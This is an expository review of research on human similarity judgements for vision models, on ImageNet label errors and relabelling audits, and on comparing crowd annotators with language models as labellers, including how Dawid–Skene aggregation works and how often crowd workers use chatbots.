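In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks directly on NIGHTS and measured the effect on a wide range of tasks.

| Task | Effect of training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Finding a garment from a customer's photo among shop photos | Better in 18 of 18 comparisons |
| Counting objects | Better in 35 of 36 |
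| Estimating depth | Better in 27 of 36 |
| Outlining objects and regions | Better in 16 of 20 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs | Mostly worse |
| Classifying specialised images, such as satellite pictures | Mixed |

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one includes several measures of the same network on the same pictures. Still, some of the improvements are large. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, ranked the right garment first 4.6% of the time before the further training and 8.6% afterwards.

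Which tasks improved depends on how the pictures that people compared differ. The three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour and often the number of objects. If someone judges that a picture of three apples looks more like another picture of three apples than like a picture of five, that judgement provides information about counting. Judging similarity by such features may hurt classification, because two birds in the same pose can belong to different species.

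Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with equal numbers of triplets from three other sources. Training on THINGS made counting and garment retrieval worse. Judgements about small image patches with blur, noise or colour changes made little difference, as did ImageNet triplets labelled by category instead of human judgement. So different sets of human similarity judgements give a network different targets. Fu and colleagues' results support this, since training on NIGHTS made their networks agree more with people about distorted patches and less with people about THINGS.

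These controls rule out the possibility that extra training on any set of triplets would have helped, but they do not show whether the NIGHTS labels had to come from people. Before any training on NIGHTS, a combination of three existing networks matched 90.8% of the human choices, so synthetic labels from that combination would differ from the human ones on fewer than one triplet in ten. Training other networks on each set of labels would show how much this difference matters, and the AligNet results suggest the effect could be small.

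The loss in classification may also depend on when the human judgements are used. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used NIGHTS to initialise a CLIP network before training it on captioned pictures. They report improvements across 29 classification tests, without further training for those tests. If the human judgements come first, later training can presumably restore any distinctions between species or breeds that they blurred.

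### Stronger networks have less to gain

In Sundaram and colleagues' results, DINO improved on 27 of 28 measures of depth and outlining, while its successor DINOv2 improved on only 16. This may be partly because DINOv2's original training had included pictures from several of the test datasets. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, SigLIP2, a 2025 successor to SigLIP, started from a higher level and also gained less than its predecessor. It still improved on most of the one-shot and unfamiliar-breed tests, but the effect on altered and unusual versions of ImageNet was negligible or negative.

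General-purpose chatbots can answer odd-one-out questions without special training. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority on 61.3% of the three-category triplets in Levels, about as often as one person does but less often than the AligNet networks. Google has released stronger models since. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested recent specialised image networks on THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS and found that they still generally agreed less with people about broad similarities, the gap that AligNet was meant to close.

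Image models may not need human judgements to learn some kinds of similarity. *From Images to Perception* (2025) describes a small network modelled on early stages of human vision and trained only to reconstruct pictures. Its perceptual properties correlated strongly with human judgements, especially when training included moderate noise and blur. This approach probably works better for how pictures look than for what they mean, because reconstructing a lizard doesn't require a network to represent it as more similar to a horse than to a leaf.

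### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that more agreement with people does not always help a network. Among the 491 vision models they compared, those with high or low agreement learned better from a few examples than those in between, as their mathematical analysis had predicted. Models with high agreement also coped better with misleading pictures and changes of setting. The paper concludes that human alignment is often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary.

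The AligNet results fit the right-hand side of the U, since agreement with people and one-shot accuracy mostly rose together. The control students, which copied the teacher without human choices, fit less well. On THINGS, the ImageNet-trained classifiers matched people 35% to 39% of the time at first, 47% to 50% as control students, and 59% to 61% with AligNet. If intermediate agreement were a handicap in itself, the control students should have struggled, yet they got most of the one-shot improvement. This doesn't refute the U, because nobody knows where its lowest point lies for these networks, and copying a strong teacher changes much more than agreement with people. But it suggests that a network's agreement score is a weak predictor of whether a particular kind of training will help.

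The U-shaped curve also depends on how agreement with people is defined. Training on NIGHTS increases a network's agreement with people on one set of judgements and reduces it on another, so the same network could move right or left along the curve depending on which set is used to measure agreement.

A direct test would be to train copies of one network to different levels of agreement with the same judgements and measure each copy's performance. Sundaram and colleagues came close by varying the length of training on NIGHTS. Garment retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above its original level. This pattern looks more like an upside-down U, but the decline could be ordinary overfitting, in which case longer training may also have reduced agreement with people on new triplets.

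## ImageNet: labels that annotators were asked to confirm

AligNet's student models trained on photographs from ImageNet, which researchers have used for over a decade to measure progress in image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made the dataset famous. The standard version has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation photographs. Each label came from a search query, and annotators on Mechanical Turk only judged whether it fitted the photograph.

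### Search first, then ask

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They searched for each class on several search engines, adding synonyms, the name of the parent category and translations to their queries. A photograph found by searching for "whippet dog" could enter the dataset only as a whippet. Annotators saw a definition of the class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate photographs. They ticked every photograph that contained a whippet, whatever else was in it, and the creators kept those that a convincing majority of annotators had ticked.

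Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that these annotators did not know what the other 999 classes were, so they could not tell how fine a distinction the label required. Even if they had known, few could have told ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart.

Such a check can leave the accuracy of the labels almost entirely dependent on the search engine, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 900 of 1,000 search results for a terrier breed really show that breed, and the other 100 show other terriers. A majority of annotators confirms 95% of the correct photographs, but also 80% of the wrong ones. The dataset then contains 855 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, so 91.4% are correct, compared with 90% before the check.

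### Confirming and choosing

Tsipras and colleagues tested which other labels annotators would have confirmed if asked. They took 10,000 validation photographs and collected about 14 possible labels for each, consisting of the original label and the top predictions of ten image models. Nine annotators answered the original question for each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photographs, they confirmed another label at least as often as the original one. Even when a photograph showed a single object, they often confirmed several labels that could not all be right.

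The researchers then showed new annotators the most plausible labels side by side and asked them to choose one label for each object and say which object was the main one. Far fewer labels got support from at least two people. Some of this drop was inevitable, because nine people who each name one main object can give at most four labels two votes. The two groups also saw different sets of labels, so this was not a randomised test of question design like those in the hate-speech research. And labels guessed by a model are probably harder to reject than ordinary search errors. Still, the reason for the difference is clear enough, since an annotator who can't tell two terriers apart can say "yes" to both when asked about each separately, but has to pick one when they appear together.

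The second task also showed that more than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these 2,156 photographs, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. For instance, a photograph labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, may mostly show a military uniform. Image models still predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random, apparently because they had learned which object the search was for.

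Some classes overlap so much that better annotators would not have helped. ImageNet has separate classes for "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and for laptop and notebook computers. On the worst pairs, none of the models told the two classes apart much better than chance.

### The first relabelling studies

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set by letting annotators compare several labels at once. The candidate labels came from the predictions of six image models. On about half of the photographs, all six models' predictions matched the original label, and the researchers kept that label without consulting annotators. For the other 24,889 photographs, five annotators per task considered up to eight labels together. They answered "yes" or "no" to a label if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

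The researchers combined the answers with a statistical model that estimates each annotator's error rate. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, because non-experts often confuse species. The resulting labels, called ReaL, allow more than one class per photograph. They cover 46,837 photographs, and the other 3,163 have no label.

The original ImageNet label was among the accepted labels for 90.0% of the photographs with a ReaL label. Two image models' predictions were among them slightly more often, for about 90.5%. One of these models had helped to propose the labels, which may have given it an advantage, but the other had not.

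Gains in accuracy on the original labels had also begun to bring smaller gains on ReaL. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the reason is that models learned to predict the search query used to find each photograph. For example, most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet classes too. A model that picked a valid label at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, while two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. Some of this may reflect real differences in the images, since a search for "desktop computer" probably returns photographs that show the whole machine.

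Beyer and colleagues also tested cleaner training labels, using a model instead of people to find the errors. They removed the roughly 10% of training photographs whose label disagreed with the prediction of a strong model that had not trained on those photographs. A standard network trained on the rest scored 83.7% on ReaL, compared with 82.9% when trained on the full set, and the gain grew to 1.7 points with much longer training. So a model can improve a training set that people have already checked, at least when those people only had to confirm a proposed label. This model, however, had learned from additional data outside ImageNet.

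A year later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged items whose label seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk annotators then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets, and compared the original label with the model's alternative. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three annotators chose it alone, so an item also counted if most annotators thought both labels applied. By this measure, 0.15% of MNIST labels, 0.5% of CIFAR-10 labels and 5.8% of ImageNet labels were wrong, and the average over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

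The ImageNet figure excludes errors that the algorithm did not flag. Experts who spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with the crowd's five, found problems with 16% of a sample of unflagged photographs, which suggested a total closer to 20%. This total also includes photographs for which both the original label and the alternative are valid. Without those, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong or doubtful.

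Correcting the test labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models. The ranking changed greatly only on the 1,428 photographs for which the crowd had agreed on a replacement label. On those, NASNet, the best model on the original labels, fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, an older and much smaller network, rose from last place to first. Some reversal is unavoidable here, because a model that predicts the wrong official label cannot also predict the right one. The replacement labels also came from the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, which probably helped both models.

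Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such photographs made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. This is a reason for caution about model rankings on noisier datasets, but it does not mean that the published ImageNet rankings were wrong.

### What later audits found

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough audit so far, in which seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. Before labelling a class, the annotators looked through its photographs and wrote a definition that fitted them, whereas the original process started with the class name. This exposed misleading names such as "tiger cat", a class that contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

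About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. The counts behind this figure are:

- 1,886 photographs that show no ImageNet class at all
- 2,763 with one correct class, which is not the official one
- 1,387 with several correct classes, none of them the official one

A third of all photographs had more than one valid label, compared with 15% in ReaL and 22% in the study by Tsipras and colleagues. These rates depend heavily on the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the answers depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so the team asked instead for objects that stand out on first viewing.

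The new labels changed accuracy most for models that had not trained on ImageNet's labels. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. On the 2,763 photographs with one correct class and a wrong official label, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%, a reversal like the one with the ambiguous digits. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier relabelling of 625 classes that mostly left out hard-to-distinguish animals, reported that the gap between the two kinds of model almost halved. On the full set, the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrank by only about a quarter.

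Even trained annotators made many mistakes. In a case study for the partial relabelling, they re-examined difficult photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and in about half of the cases they adopted its label or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people working with model suggestions label better than either does alone, and that a language model alone labels better than an untrained crowd. The case study supports the first claim fairly well, but the second rests more on the team's experience and earlier research than on a direct comparison on these photographs. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model suggestions may also bias the labels towards those that models tend to give. This would inflate the scores of similar models tested on those labels.

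Labelling errors are much more common in test sets built from photographs that models get wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and a model disagrees with half of those labels and misclassifies 5% of the correctly labelled photographs. The model then appears to fail on 95 photographs, 50 of which are mislabelled, so over half of a test set built from these failures would have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds this effect in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 photographs. It estimates that 36% of the labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for errors that its judges missed. About half of the collection comes from ImageNet. The ReaL annotators had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of those photographs, compared with 6% for the validation set as a whole.

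### Keeping the photographs with the most votes

Selecting photographs by human votes can also go wrong even if every annotator is careful. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 candidate photographs for a class. For 800 of them, 50% of the population would say "yes" to each photograph, and for the other 200, 90% would. The researcher asks ten people about each photograph and keeps those with at least eight "yes" votes.

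About 186 of the clear photographs pass, along with about 44 of the unclear ones, because a photograph with a true share of 50% gets eight or more votes out of ten about 5% of the time. The average vote share of the kept photographs is 90%, but their true average is only 82%. Votes from ten new annotators would reveal the difference, but the original votes can't, because the researcher kept the photographs that scored high on them. For the same reason, a soft label computed from the original votes would give the proposed label too much probability.

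This problem affected ImageNet-v2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's procedure. To make the two sets equally difficult, they had about ten annotators judge each candidate photograph, then selected photographs whose vote shares matched those in ImageNet. Image models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that photographs with equal vote shares can differ in difficulty. In the example above, photographs with exactly eight votes have an average true share of 71%. In an already filtered collection of 800 clear photographs and 200 unclear ones, that average is 88%. ImageNet had already been filtered and the new candidates had not, so matching on votes put less recognisable photographs into the new set.

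Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new annotators about each photograph. The average vote share was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas in the original votes ImageNet-v2 had the slightly higher average, 73% compared with 71%. Both averages rose, probably because the researchers screened annotators more strictly, but stricter screening should not have changed which dataset had the higher average.

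They attribute 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy to this bias, which leaves 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained. This split depends on a statistical model of the true vote shares. Reweighting ImageNet-v2 with the new votes alone explains 6.0 points, and a standard correction for the remaining noise raises that to 7.1. The original data support the same explanation, since repeating the selection with five annotators per photograph instead of ten widened the drop from 12 to 14 points. The unexplained part could come from real differences between the photographs, from models tuned too closely to the old test set, or from differences between annotators that the correction does not account for.

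### Training on galaxies that volunteers agree about

Researchers also use vote thresholds to choose training data, expecting items with high agreement to have better labels. Sucar and colleagues tested this with Galaxy Zoo 1, in which volunteers sorted galaxies into ellipticals, two kinds of spiral, mergers and a few other classes. They measured agreement by adding the squares of the vote shares, so a unanimous vote scores 1 and a vote of 80% to 20% scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They trained the same network on galaxies above various thresholds, always with the majority label as the target.

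| Minimum agreement | Training images | Mergers among them | Accuracy on test images above the same threshold | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6,166 | 6 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| 0.9 | 21,410 | 22 | 99.7% | 74.0% |
| 0.7 | 108,031 | 262 | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| 0.5 | 230,593 | 1,385 | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 397,476 | 5,884 | 93.1% | 90.9% |

The two accuracy columns support opposite conclusions. Sucar and colleagues say that higher agreement produces better models, which fits the results when the test images have passed the same filter. On the full test set, accuracy rose each time the threshold was loosened, and the network trained only on unanimous galaxies did worst. Anyone who filters both the training and test data will see 99% accuracy and may not notice that the network misclassifies nearly a third of all galaxies.

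The filter removes some kinds of galaxy more than others. A threshold of 0.7 keeps 27% of the images that pass the loosest threshold, but 36% of the spirals and only 4% of the mergers (colliding galaxies). Requiring unanimity leaves six mergers, too few to learn from. It also distorts the proportions of the other classes. Spirals make up 44% of the unanimous images but 12% of the largest training set, so a network trained on the unanimous images will probably predict far too many spirals.

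The strictest training set is also 64 times smaller than the largest, and the researchers did not train on a random sample of the same size drawn from all agreement levels. The results therefore do not show how much of the loss comes from missing the difficult galaxies and how much from having less data. Size alone probably doesn't explain the loss, because training on the same 6,166 images gave 99% accuracy on test galaxies that annotators labelled unanimously.

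The accuracy figures measure agreement with the volunteers' majority, which is itself uncertain for the most disputed galaxies. Volunteers can also agree on a wrong label. If they all mistake a faint spiral for an elliptical, the galaxy passes even the strictest filter. Sucar and colleagues used the votes without the Galaxy Zoo team's correction for this error because that correction was not available for every class.

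## Scientific abstracts labelled by crowd workers and by GPT-4

Volkov and colleagues think that a language model alone labels photographs better than an untrained crowd, but they did not compare the two directly. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) did so for text in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, giving the same scientific abstracts to annotators on Mechanical Turk and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The labels date from August and September 2023, and the result is dated because several generations of models have followed GPT-4 and Mechanical Turk has closed. The crowd results are still instructive because 40 people labelled every item and the researchers compared eight ways of combining their answers.

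### A screened crowd that mostly guessed

The task comes from CODA-19, a dataset of biomedical abstracts split into sentence fragments. Annotators sort each fragment into one of five classes: background, purpose, method, finding or contribution, and other. He et al. used 3,177 fragments from 200 papers published in 2022 or later, to keep the test material out of GPT-4's training data. A pathologist who had helped write the labelling scheme labelled every fragment, and her labels served as the answer key. A doctoral student in informatics also labelled every fragment, and his or her labels matched the pathologist's on 85.9% of them.

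Earlier studies had favoured language models. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites one by Gilardi et al. in which ChatGPT beat crowd annotators by about 25 percentage points at a thirtieth of the cost. He et al. objected that many such studies judged annotators one by one and did little to remove careless ones, so they tried to test the crowd more fairly. Their annotators had to live in the United States, have at least 3,000 approved tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, and pass a paid qualification task.

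Half of those who qualified used a basic interface, a plain form with the instructions at the top. The other half used an advanced one from the original CODA-19 project, with a colour-coded overview of the labels and a time lock to prevent rushing. Twenty people labelled each abstract on each interface. The researchers released 50 abstracts at a time, checked the annotators against ten abstracts that the doctoral student had labelled, and barred those who seemed careless. They then deleted all the barred annotators' work, which left 134 of 216 people on the basic interface and 129 of 199 on the advanced one.

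The remaining votes were still inaccurate. Most annotators labelled 20% to 30% of the fragments correctly, and random guessing among the five classes would give 20%. The majority label was correct for 52.2% of fragments on the basic interface and 49.0% on the advanced one. GPT-4, given the same instructions, labelled 83.6% correctly. The crowd's labels could compete with GPT-4's only if the votes of the few good annotators counted more than the rest.

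### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. One annotator's matrix might show that she recognises 90% of findings but calls half of all purposes "background".

Nobody knows the matrices or the true labels in advance, so the method estimates them in turn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps:

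1. Treat the matrices as known, and compute the probability that item i belongs to each class k: P(yᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k). Here πₖ is the share of items in class k, zᵢₘ is annotator m's answer, and θₘ(j | k) is the probability that this annotator answers j when the true class is k.
2. Treat those probabilities as known, and re-estimate the matrices. θₘ(j | k) is the sum of P(yᵢ = k) over the items that annotator m labelled j, divided by the sum over all the items that m labelled. The new πₖ is the average of P(yᵢ = k).

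Vote shares can supply the first set of probabilities, and the two steps then alternate until the numbers stop changing.

Take three annotators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and two equally common classes. The first annotator answers A and the other two answer B. The first step gives

A: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

B: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

so A has a probability of 0.072 / 0.090 = 0.8, and the majority loses. In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a mistake for the first annotator, and the reverse for the other two. An accuracy of p is in effect worth ln(p / (1 − p)) votes, which is 2.20 for 90% and 0.41 for 60%. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one.

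The accuracies can be estimated from how often annotators agree, provided their errors are independent. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items, and the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52%. If p is an annotator's accuracy and a = 2p − 1, two annotators agree at a rate of (1 + a₁a₂)/2. The three agreement rates then give a₁a₂ = 0.16, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.04, so a₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives the first annotator's accuracy as 90% without an answer key. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance.

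Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate both of their accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

### One true answer and independent errors

Dawid–Skene improves on majority voting when both of the model's assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators with independent errors, and Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels.

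The first assumption is that every item has one true answer. Suppose ten annotators, each right 70% of the time, split 6 to 4. Dawid–Skene gives the majority's answer a probability of 84%. If a hundred such annotators split 60 to 40, the probability rises above 99.9999%, although the proportions are the same. The method treats the 40 as mistaken even if their reading is also valid. CODA-19 has items with more than one valid reading, such as fragments that state both a purpose and a method. When He and colleagues examined 200 fragments on which their best crowd labels contradicted the pathologist, they attributed 65 of the disagreements to ambiguity.

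Annotators who share a source are not independent. If the two weaker annotators above both copy a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, each still agrees with the first annotator on 58% of items, but they agree with each other on all of them. The same arithmetic then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the two who copy and 58% for the careful annotator. Language models used as annotators create the same problem because they have similar training data. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites work by Balasubramanian and colleagues showing that correlated errors can change which label is the best choice.

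### GPT-4 as one more annotator

A simplified version, one-coin Dawid–Skene, replaces the confusion matrix with a single accuracy for each annotator. With five classes, this leaves one number to estimate per annotator instead of 20, which helps when data are scarce. Another method, MACE, estimates how likely each annotator is to be answering without regard to the item. The table shows accuracy against the pathologist's labels, with barred annotators removed.

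| Method | Basic interface | Advanced interface | Advanced interface plus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 60.4% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| One-coin Dawid–Skene | 67.1% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| MACE | 67.5% | 80.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4's labels were 83.6% accurate, and no method of aggregating the crowd's labels did better. The two best combinations of crowd and GPT-4 labels were more accurate than GPT-4 alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The crowd and GPT-4 made different mistakes. Crowd labels aggregated with the one-coin model correctly identified 85% of the findings, compared with 78% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 correctly identified more of every other class. The crowd's labels cost $4,508 in total, and GPT-4's cost $122.

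The 81.5% and 87.5% figures make the crowd look more accurate than it was, because they come from the best-performing methods, which the researchers could identify only by checking against the correct labels. Someone who buys labels because no correct ones exist could not do this. Averaged over all eight methods, accuracy was 63.1% for the crowd on the advanced interface and 74.4% with GPT-4 added.

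The best results are also fragile. With the barred annotators' labels still included, the one-coin method scored 51.7% on the advanced interface. Adding GPT-4 to the same crowd raised the score to 87.3%, a bigger change than one extra voter should make. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each round of the method's alternating steps improves the fit until it reaches a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. In a crowd of guessers, the method can probably rate a few people with the same bad habit as reliable until a better voter's labels change the estimate.

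### Language models since GPT-4

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The three researchers, all doctoral students in the field, labelled the same 100 texts per task without discussing them. On the seven tasks where they agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and the models' alpha with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

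Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one task. They consistently agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Agreement with three political scientists does not make a label correct, and vague instructions caused part of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too.

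The results are similar in *Auto-Features* (November 2026), a dataset about car features, where a language model agreed with human annotators slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.68 against 0.64 on a chance-corrected score). For labels that follow from a written rule, then, a good 2026 model does about as well as an additional attentive person, and untrained crowds no longer have the advantage that once justified their cost.

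### The majority answer and the spread

A model can match the majority label on every item and still get the label distribution wrong.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four small language models label 2,000 Reddit comments. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, choosing from 28 categories. The researchers compared these answers with the human votes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence from the human votes was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on the dataset's human labels. The rank correlation between a model's entropy and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

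Each comment received only three to five votes, so the human distributions are noisy and no model could match them exactly. Some of the comments may also have been in RoBERTa's training data, since both came from the same collection. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that asking a model the same question 40 times is a poor substitute for asking 40 people.

Combining labels from many different models has limited benefit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models each choose one label for items that many people had already labelled. If m people drawn at random label an item, the expected squared distance between their vote shares and the full human distribution is proportional to 1/m, so a model panel's error can be converted into the number of people who would have the same expected error. On three tasks, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people.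 The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most 4.0 people, because the models err in the same direction and their errors do not average out.

Model output partly reflects where people disagree. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, the models' labels conflicted with each other much more on texts that the three researchers disagreed about. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that model uncertainty about content-moderation messages also rose with annotator disagreement.

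Researchers can also ask the model for probabilities instead of a single answer. In November 2026, Wang and Li did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They used news sentences that five people had each sorted into factual, opinionated or mixed. The models' probabilities diverged from the human votes by 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for their top answers alone. The improvement was smaller for comments labelled for hate speech, where Luna's divergence, for example, fell from 0.29 to 0.27.

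Any softening of the labels, such as label smoothing, would produce some of that improvement, and Wang and Li did not test a smoothed version of the top answers. But they also compared sentences for which a model gave the same top answer. When that answer was "factual" or "opinion", the share of human votes for it generally rose with the model's stated probability. Smoothing could not produce this pattern, because it gives all sentences with the same top answer the same label. There was no comparable trend for "mixed".

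Wang and Li wanted the labels for regressions, such as whether opinionated sentences are more common in partisan outlets. They corrected the model's output with a sample of human labels, replacing each value with

g + (S/π)(Y − g)

where g is the model's value, Y is the human label, π is the chance that the item enters the human sample, and S is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Say the model gives "opinion" 0.7, the human label is 1 and π is 0.1. The corrected value is 3.7 if the item is in the sample and 0.7 otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. The model's errors cancel out in this way, and a better g only reduces the noise. After correction, probabilities gave more accurate regression estimates than top answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with errors 3% to 21% smaller. Without any human labels they were better in only five of the nine. Wang and Li trained no classifier on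 the probabilities, so their value as training targets is still open.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

All of these comparisons assume that people produced the human labels. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate of how often they do not. In June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, then ran the 46 summaries through a classifier trained to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. It flagged 33% to 46% of them as ChatGPT's, depending on the confidence threshold. The classifier had been 99% accurate on summaries of known origin, and at the stricter threshold it flagged none of the five summaries typed without pasting. The small sample adds more uncertainty than the classifier's errors, with a 95% interval of 31% to 61% for the upper estimate.

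A month later, a larger team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated language model use at 33% to 35%. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried to prevent it with another 720 people. Asking them directly not to use a language model and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people who left near-certain signs of use, such as pasted pieces of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

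These rates are weak evidence about other kinds of work, because summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Xu and Malkin had flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for suspected model use. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

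The newest figure is far lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific users to their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of submissions (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable rise over time. A language model classified whether ChatGPT had contributed, and its labels matched a human coder's on 88 of 100 submissions. Its errors can't change the rate much, because only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. The lack of histories from other chatbots is a bigger limitation, because three quarters of the participants used one regularly. However, everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the rate.

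### What happens to labels bought as human

Half of the AI-assisted submissions in the Prolific data involved fixed options or other bounded answers, as most labelling does. Prolific's detector checks only free text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions explicitly forbade AI. Requiring a high approval rate therefore does not screen out participants who use AI.

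The effect of chatbot copying on a soft label depends on how many annotators do it. If 60% of people would choose A, 40% would choose B, and the chatbot always outputs A, the label for A rises from 0.60 to only 0.604 when 1% of answers are copied. It rises to 0.73 when 33% are copied and to 0.93 when 83.7% are. Some datasets can be badly affected even when the average is 1%, because 5% of the annotators produced 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of these annotators labels a large part of a small dataset, that part is synthetic even though it was paid for as human work.

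Filters based on agreement may make this worse. People who copy the same chatbot agree with each other, so Dawid–Skene can rate them above careful annotators, as in the example of the two copyists. For a task like CODA-19, this might raise accuracy if the chatbot is better than the crowd. He and colleagues could not rule out copying, but annotators who were right 20% to 30% of the time were clearly not relying on GPT-4. Copying does more damage when researchers want the spread of human answers, or when they use crowd labels to test a language model, because the model then gets credit for agreeing with a chatbot.

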